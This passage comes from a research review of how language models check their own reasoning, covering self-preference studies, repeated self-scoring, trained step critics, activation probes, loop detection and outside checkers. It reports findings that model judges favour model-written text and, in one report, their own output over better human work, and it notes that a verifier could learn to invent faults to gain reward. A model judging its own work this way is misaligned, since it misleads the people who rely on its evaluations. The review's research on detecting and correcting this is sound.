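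*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, October 2026) reanalysed an experiment that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025. Five models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films, and the same models chose between these and descriptions written by people. Żatuchin adjusted for how much the judges overall liked each model's writing and how much each judge liked model-written text in general. The estimated preference for the judge's own writing was then 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6).

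All five models did strongly prefer text written by models. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The study would very probably have detected a 5-point preference for a judge's own writing, but it covers only models released by 2024. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest.

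That shared taste may help explain a more recent observation. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported that models preferred their own output to better human work. This is a serious failing in a judge, but because the comparison was with human work, it can't show whether the models favor their own output in particular or model-written text in general.

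### Accepting a correction

A model might also resist changes to its own work. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested this with drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as to include a certain word. A program confirmed that each draft broke the instruction and that a proposed edit fixed it. The model that wrote the draft then decided whether to accept the edit in the same conversation, and a different model decided whether to accept it in a new conversation.

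Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to 2.7, so models showed no detectable extra resistance to edits of their own drafts. When they did reject an edit to their own draft, they nearly always gave a flaw in the edit as the reason, such as a new word that spoiled a limerick's rhyme.

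The comparison is rough because the second model was always from a different family. Models rejected their own reasoning 14% to 18% of the time, while the other models rejected it 9% to 44% of the time, depending on how strict they were. Guey and Bougault say they could have missed effects smaller than about 13 points, and they tested only mid-range models.

The task also supplied the edit. As in the work by Tyen and colleagues, accepting or making a correction is easier than finding the fault. A model could accept every good edit to its trace without being able to tell which steps need editing.

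### What carries over to redundant steps

None of these studies had models label redundant or irrelevant steps in both their own traces and other models' traces. The early work on self-correction, Self-Correction Bench and DeltaBench's 36% gap all concern errors. The studies by Pombal and colleagues and by Guey and Bougault concern whether an output meets a requirement, and the other self-preference studies mostly compare whole answers. DeltaBench has labels for useful sections, but He and colleagues scored critics only on finding errors.

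Gaps in knowledge that the writer and checker share may do less harm when the fault is repetition. A model that lacks the right price of the pads can still detect that S5 repeats the total in S4, because both are in the text. Judging relevance depends more on understanding the question. If the model wrongly assumes that customers get a discount for buying two kinds of item, that mistake can lead it to write S3 and then to keep it when checking.

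A model checking its own reasoning could keep too many steps because of self-preference, especially if the prompt identifies the steps as its own. It could also cut too many because the reasoning is familiar. A test therefore has to count both the redundant steps the model misses and the needed steps it flags.

DeltaBench already contains most of what such a test needs. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview are both open models, so researchers could have each one label the sections of both models' traces as useful or not, in separate calls that don't reveal which model wrote the trace. They could then average the results as in the invented table above. They should leave out sections with errors, because a section can also be useless because it is wrong. The traces have about 20,000 sections in total, including those from Gemini, which should be enough to detect a fairly small difference.

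## Ways to make self-judgement more reliable

When a model checks its own reasoning, repeating the same question can remove only the errors that vary between calls. To fix errors that recur every time, developers have to train the model as a critic, use a signal other than its stated verdict, or add a check from outside the model.

### Asking more than once

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured both sorts of error. They had a model write 128 solutions to the same problem and score them itself. For each pair of one wrong and one right solution, p is the probability that the wrong one scores at least as high as the right one. The ranking error is the average of p over all pairs, and each p splits into two parts:

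p = p² + p(1 − p).

If p is the probability that the model ranks the pair wrongly, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). The squared bias is large when the model is usually wrong, and the variance is large when its ranking changes from one attempt to the next. At p = 0.5 the model is guessing, and both are 0.25. At p = 0.9 the model makes the same mistake on most attempts, so the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is only 0.09.

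Suppose the model compares each pair nine times and goes with the majority:

| Chance of error in one comparison | Squared bias | Variance | Chance of error in a vote of nine | Squared bias of the vote | Variance of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | under 0.01 |

Voting helps when the model favours the right solution, even slightly. It does nothing when the model is guessing, and it makes matters worse when the model favours the wrong solution. This is why bias falls at first with more votes, then stops falling.

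Buvanesh and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged scores instead of counting votes. They tested two small open models on competition mathematics, programming and puzzles. Going from 10 to 20 rounds of scoring cut the variance by 19–28% and changed the squared bias by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66–87% of the ranking error. The team estimates, by extending the fitted curve, that this share would reach 91–99% with unlimited rounds.

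SCORPIO shuffles the 128 solutions, divides them into groups of four and has the model score the four solutions in each group in one call. It repeats this with new groups and averages each solution's scores. A round takes 32 calls, instead of the 128 needed to score solutions one at a time, so the same budget allows more rounds. On mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 percentage points above that of the strongest alternative, and it matched that alternative's best at 17–41% lower cost. On programming problems, the methods ended up with about the same accuracy.

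Comparing solutions can also remove some of the bias that repetition does not. One problem asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers, which is 1/576. Many solutions assume without reason that all three numbers are greater than 1, and arrive at 576. When the model scored one of these wrong solutions alone, it gave 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 attempts. When it scored the same solution in random groups of four, it gave a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 attempts. In one of the group calls, the model identified the false assumption as the reason the final answers differed. Taking the most common answer would have failed, since 67 of the 128 solutions gave 576 and only 45 gave 1/576.

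Larger groups don't always reduce the bias, and groups of eight increased it on programming problems. A good deal of bias remained even in groups of four. The share of problems where the model chose a correct solution was on average 14.3 percentage points below the share where it had written at least one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, also levelled off when choosing among eight attempts at command-line tasks, about 9 points below the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt.

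SCORPIO also works on unfinished solutions. In one test, the model paused every 2,048 tokens to score its partial solutions and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter. With gpt-oss-20b, this beat the strongest alternative by 10 points on programming problems.

None of these tests involved redundancy labels, but the same reasoning applies to them. Take the critic from the earlier worked example, which catches 80% of unnecessary steps and wrongly flags 10% of needed ones, and ask it three times about each step. If its errors are random, the results for traces with 12 needed steps are:

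| Delete a step if the critic flags it in | Needed steps deleted | Traces damaged | Unnecessary steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| one call out of one | 10% | 72% | 80% |
| at least two calls out of three | 2.8% | 29% | 90% |
| all three calls | 0.1% | 1% | 51% |

If the critic instead flags the same tenth of the needed steps every time, all three rules do the same damage. A real critic probably falls between these two cases. Repeating the question is still worthwhile, because a step that gets different labels in different calls is a good candidate for UNSURE. But three matching labels don't show that the label is right. The critic might do better if it compared the trace with and without S5, as SCORPIO compares solutions, though Buvanesh and colleagues didn't test this.

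### Training a model to reject its own steps

Correcting an error that a critic makes repeatedly requires changing the critic itself. Xiong and colleagues found in an audit that most changes in value between neighbouring steps are too small to measure, so they designed a training method, Self-Step Rejection, that compares each point in the trace with the start of the problem. A gradual loss of value becomes measurable once it has built up.

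The labels come from rollouts. Suppose the model solves a problem in 80% of attempts from the question alone. The barrier is 30% below that, at 56%. The model writes a trace in chunks of up to 2,048 tokens, and the team estimates its chance of success after each chunk:

| Chunk | Estimated chance of success | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | accept |
| 2 | 58% | none, too close to the barrier |
| 3 | 25% | reject |
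| 4 | 19% | none, after the first rejection |

The fourth chunk gets no label because it may be good work, with all the damage done by the third. When the team instead labelled every chunk below the barrier "reject", the trained model's accuracy was 7.5 points lower. The test for "too close" is fairly lenient, since an estimate only has to be more than one standard error from the barrier. With at most 16 rollouts per chunk, some labels will be wrong.

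The team then trains a small set of added weights, called the gate, on the same model that writes the traces. The gate is active only while the model scores a chunk, so the generator doesn't change. Part of the training compares several alternative chunks that start from the same point, so that the gate can't do well just by detecting hard problems. Without these comparisons, accuracy was 6.1 points lower. In a final stage, the gate makes decisions throughout whole solutions, and training rewards it when the answers are right.

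When the model solves a new problem, it works in a loop:

1. The generator writes one chunk.
2. The gate scores it.
3. If the score is high enough, the chunk joins the trace and the generator moves on.
4. If not, the generator discards the chunk and writes another from the same point.

The generator gets at most eight attempts at each point, and the gate can reject at most 12 chunks per problem. If it rejects all eight attempts, the system keeps the highest-scoring one. On one problem about filling a number grid, Qwen3-14B wrote a chunk that added a rule the problem didn't contain. The gate rejected it, the next attempt used only the stated rules, and the model then reached the right answer, which it had missed in an ordinary run.

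The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition problems, with the number of tokens relative to an ordinary run in brackets:

| Model | Ordinary run | Random rejection | Self-Step Rejection | Best method using eight full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 54.5% (1.14) | 64.6% (1.21) | 65.1% (8.24) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 20.9% (1.26) | 30.5% (1.40) | 32.5% (8.06) |
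| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 60.3% (1.14) | 66.8% (1.28) | 70.6% (7.34) |

The gains over an ordinary run are 5.4 to 10.1 points. Random rejection is the important control because a second attempt might help regardless of which chunk it replaces. It improved gpt-oss-20b by 3.6 points, so roughly a third of that model's gain may come from trying again. For the other two models, random rejection had no effect or lowered performance, which suggests the gate's choices account for their improvement.

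Self-Step Rejection is good evidence that a model can learn to judge its own work, but it can't label the steps of a trace like Ana's. A chunk of 2,048 tokens is several pages of text, and a typical trace had only about nine chunks. With chunks of 256 or 512 tokens, the gain disappeared. The gate is also trained to reject chunks that lower the chance of success. A chunk that only repeats earlier results doesn't change that chance, so it would be labelled "accept" in the training data. Training took about 200 hours per model on a machine with several high-end processors, and all the tests were in competition mathematics.

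### Rewarding accurate verdicts

Stepwise Think-Critique, in which the model judges each step as it writes, shows how much depends on what the training rewards. Xu and colleagues first had their small model imitate critiques by GPT-5. They then added rewards for right answers, and finally a reward for the critic, which it earned when its verdict on the final answer matched the truth. The critic's results changed at each stage:

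| Training | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-5 | 98.8% | 11.4% | 94.3% | 31.1% |
| With rewards for right answers | 95.7% | 21.2% | 93.9% | 31.6% |
| With rewards for right verdicts too | 89.8% | 42.6% | 85.1% | 57.3% |

When trained only by imitation, the model approved nearly everything it wrote. Rewarding accurate verdicts roughly doubled the share of wrong answers it rejected, though it still accepted more than half of them. The model also got better at judging individual steps, even though the reward covered only the last verdict in each trace. However, it rejected more correct steps than before, 15% instead of 6%.

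The figures for steps are less certain than those for answers because GPT-5-mini labelled the steps. GPT-5-mini was right about 90% of the time on final answers, where the team could check it. The trained model has only 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger one might do better after the same training.

Better verdicts helped the model choose among several solutions. When it discarded the solutions it judged wrong and took the most common answer among the rest, it did at least as well as an ordinary majority vote at every number of samples tested, and often better.

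*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) applies the idea to full mathematical proofs, where comparing final answers isn't enough. It trains a verifier to find faults in proofs, and rewards the generator for finding and repairing faults in its own proof before submitting it. Because a verifier rewarded only for finding faults could learn to invent them, the training includes "meta-verification", a second check on whether the reported faults are real. As the generator improves and its proofs get harder to judge, the system uses more computing time to verify and label them, then trains the verifier on those labels, all without human help.

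A similar second check could make redundancy labels more reliable. If a critic flags step S5 as a repeat of S1, S2 and S4, another model call can check whether those three steps contain everything in S5. This is easier than searching the whole trace for repetition, and it could catch a critic that flags every self-check by default.

Training a model to detect redundancy, however, would need a different reward. Xu and colleagues could reward verdicts automatically because a program can compare an answer with the right one, but no such program exists for redundancy in ordinary prose. The reward could instead be based on planted repetition, and the 8-billion-parameter medical critic learned well from planted faults. It could also be based on the measured effect of each step, although critics trained to predict that effect from the text fell far short of the noise ceiling.

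### Reading activations instead of verdicts

A critic's written verdict may leave out information that the model has. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* tests whether these numbers indicate which steps the answer depends on.

The team used mathematics problems that five open models could solve with written reasoning but usually not without it. Ana's problem would be too easy for this test. They removed any step that gave away the answer and cut each trace at the earliest point from which the model could finish correctly. From what was left, they searched for a small core of steps that met two conditions:

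- The model still reached the right answer in at least four of five attempts.
- The shortened text was still something the model might plausibly have written.

To guide the search, they measured how strongly each step influenced the model's predictions for later steps. They labelled steps with little direct or indirect influence on the answer "removable" and steps in the final core "important". The remaining steps, around 40–53%, got no label.

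The team then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. The probe was 80–84% accurate on a balanced set of steps, where guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged the steps by reading the text, reached at most 60%, even with the full trace, whereas the activations for a step reflect only that step and the ones before it.

The probe correctly classified "Let's analyze." as removable and "Let's compute vectors." as important, though a reader could easily dismiss both as filler. Features such as a step's length, its position and the presence of phrases like "double check" predicted the labels much less well than the activations did. The probe's accuracy fell by 8 to 25 points when it received activations from a step read without the earlier text.

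The comparison with Gemini is somewhat unfair because the probe learned from labelled examples and Gemini had none. Gemini also had to judge whether later sentences would lose their logical support, while the labels reflected influence on the model. A step can pass one test and fail the other, as S1 does for a strong model, so some of Gemini's apparent errors may be reasonable answers to the question in its prompt.

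In another experiment, which did not use the labels, the team had Gemini rank the steps by importance, then removed them starting with the least important for as long as the answer stayed the same. This left a larger core than removing steps in random order for all five models on both sets of problems. Ranking by influence left a smaller core than random order in nine of the ten cases. The random method had more steps to try, which gave it some advantage over Gemini's ranking, but a good ranking should have overcome that.

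A probe on the activations of a different model reading the same trace did about as well as a probe on the model that wrote it. The useful information therefore seems to be available to any capable reader of the text, and the weak point is turning it into a verdict. This is also evidence against the idea that a model has special insight into its own steps, at least for steps at the two extremes. In practice, it might be possible to probe an open model as it reads traces from a closed one, whose activations nobody outside the company can access.

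A probe with 82% accuracy is far too unreliable to delete steps unsupervised. If its errors were independent and equally common on both kinds of step, it would delete at least one important step in about 91% of traces with 12 important steps. Accuracy would probably be lower on the in-between steps that the team left out. The probe would be more useful as a second opinion, used to keep steps that a critic has marked as having no purpose. All the evidence so far comes from mathematics.

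### Detecting loops

Activations can also reveal repetition without any labels or training. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRE*, take the model's last-layer activations at the end of each step and treat them as a point in space. They then measure how far the reasoning moves from step t to the next:

z = d × (1 − c),

where d is the distance between the two points and c is the cosine similarity of their directions. A new approach produces a large z, and a step that adds little produces a small one. When the model goes round in circles, z rises and falls in a regular pattern. In one trace, such a pattern appeared around step 184, where the model kept repeating the same algebraic expansion.

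The method searches the most recent 32 steps for a pattern that repeats every one to eight steps. If the same strong pattern persists for several steps, the system ends the reasoning and prompts for an answer. It waits because a short burst of checking can look like a loop.

Across three DeepSeek models and three sets of math problems, this method shortened the reasoning by 14–36%. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.4 percentage points, but nearly half of that gain came from the largest model solving 21 instead of 18 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. The abstract's figure of "around 10%" fits only that result. On grade-school problems, the middle-sized model's accuracy fell by 1.5 points. A safer conclusion is that the method saves tokens with little loss of accuracy.

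Unlike the probe, *CoRE* checks directly for repetition, but it can only stop the model from writing more repeated steps, not identify the ones already written. Ana's trace is too short for this method, and a single redundant check in the middle of a long trace would leave no regular pattern. Li and colleagues didn't compare its alarms with human labels, so some alarms may have interrupted useful work.

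### Bringing in another model

The simplest outside check is to have another model judge the reasoning, which avoids a critic's preference for its own text. Buvanesh and colleagues had several models score solutions written by Qwen3.5-4B. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the ranking error fell from 0.17 to 0.07 on competition mathematics and from 0.23 to 0.13 on programming. The accuracy of the chosen solutions rose from 67.6% to 75.0% in mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% in programming.

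Much of that improvement may come from gpt-oss-20b being the stronger model. The result for Gemma-4-E4B is more informative. On programming problems, it had almost the same squared bias as Qwen judging itself (0.17 and 0.18), but the two made different mistakes. They disagreed on 13.9% of pairs, with Gemma right on 7.7% and Qwen right on 6.2%.

A second model can be useful even if it is no better than the first. Deleting a step only when both models flag it would protect needed steps that just one of them misjudges. It wouldn't help when both make the same mistake, such as treating every self-check as unnecessary.

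The outside model can be a small embedding model instead of a language model that writes verdicts. PUMA uses one to detect repeated steps. To train it, Min and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite useful steps as ones that sound natural but make no progress. Without that training, the detector saved about 42% of tokens on two reasoning models instead of 28%, but accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points instead of rising by 1.3. The untrained detector evidently confused steps that are about the same thing with steps that repeat each other.

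### Tools and proof checkers

Calculators, programs and proof checkers don't share a language model's habits, but they mostly check correctness. A calculator can confirm that 12 + 10 = 22, but not whether the trace needed the sum. A proof checker tests whether each line of a formal proof follows from the ones before, so it will accept a valid proof with any number of useless lines.

They can test redundancy indirectly, by deleting a line and running the rest. Ana's trace could become a short program:

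| Step | Line of the program | What happens if someone deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | pens = 4 × 3 | The program fails |
| S2 | pads = 2 × 5 | The program fails |
| S3 | kinds = 2 | The result is still 28 |
| S4 | total = pens + pads | The program fails |
| S5 | check that pens + pads equals total | The result is still 28 |
| S6 | change = 50 − total | The program gives no result |

The program can't fill in a missing step as a strong language model can, so this cleanly tests whether a step is logically necessary. The same approach works with a proof checker, as long as the proof doesn't use an automatic command that could fill the gap itself. The translation also shows which of S4 and S5 to keep, because one defines the total and the other only tests it.

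But whoever wrote the program made that choice, and a model checking its own reasoning would have to write the program itself. If the model thinks that $5 is the price of both pads together, it will write "pads = 5", and the program will run without errors and give 33. Much of a real trace also has no equivalent in code. A doubt about the coordinates of a point, like the one that saved the geometry solution, would probably be left out of the program, so the test would not show that it mattered.

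These outside checks differ in what they can judge:

| Check | Correctness | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Another language model | Yes, with errors | Yes, if the prompt asks for it |
| Trained embedding model | No | Repetition of the previous step |
| Calculator | Arithmetic only | No |
| Program or proof checker | Yes, for steps that someone can formalise | Only by deleting a line and running the rest |
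| Known right answer | The final answer only | Only by shortening the trace and having the model answer again |

The last row is the truncation test that Zhai and colleagues used. The test requires an already solved problem, so it is better suited to preparing training data than to checking new work.
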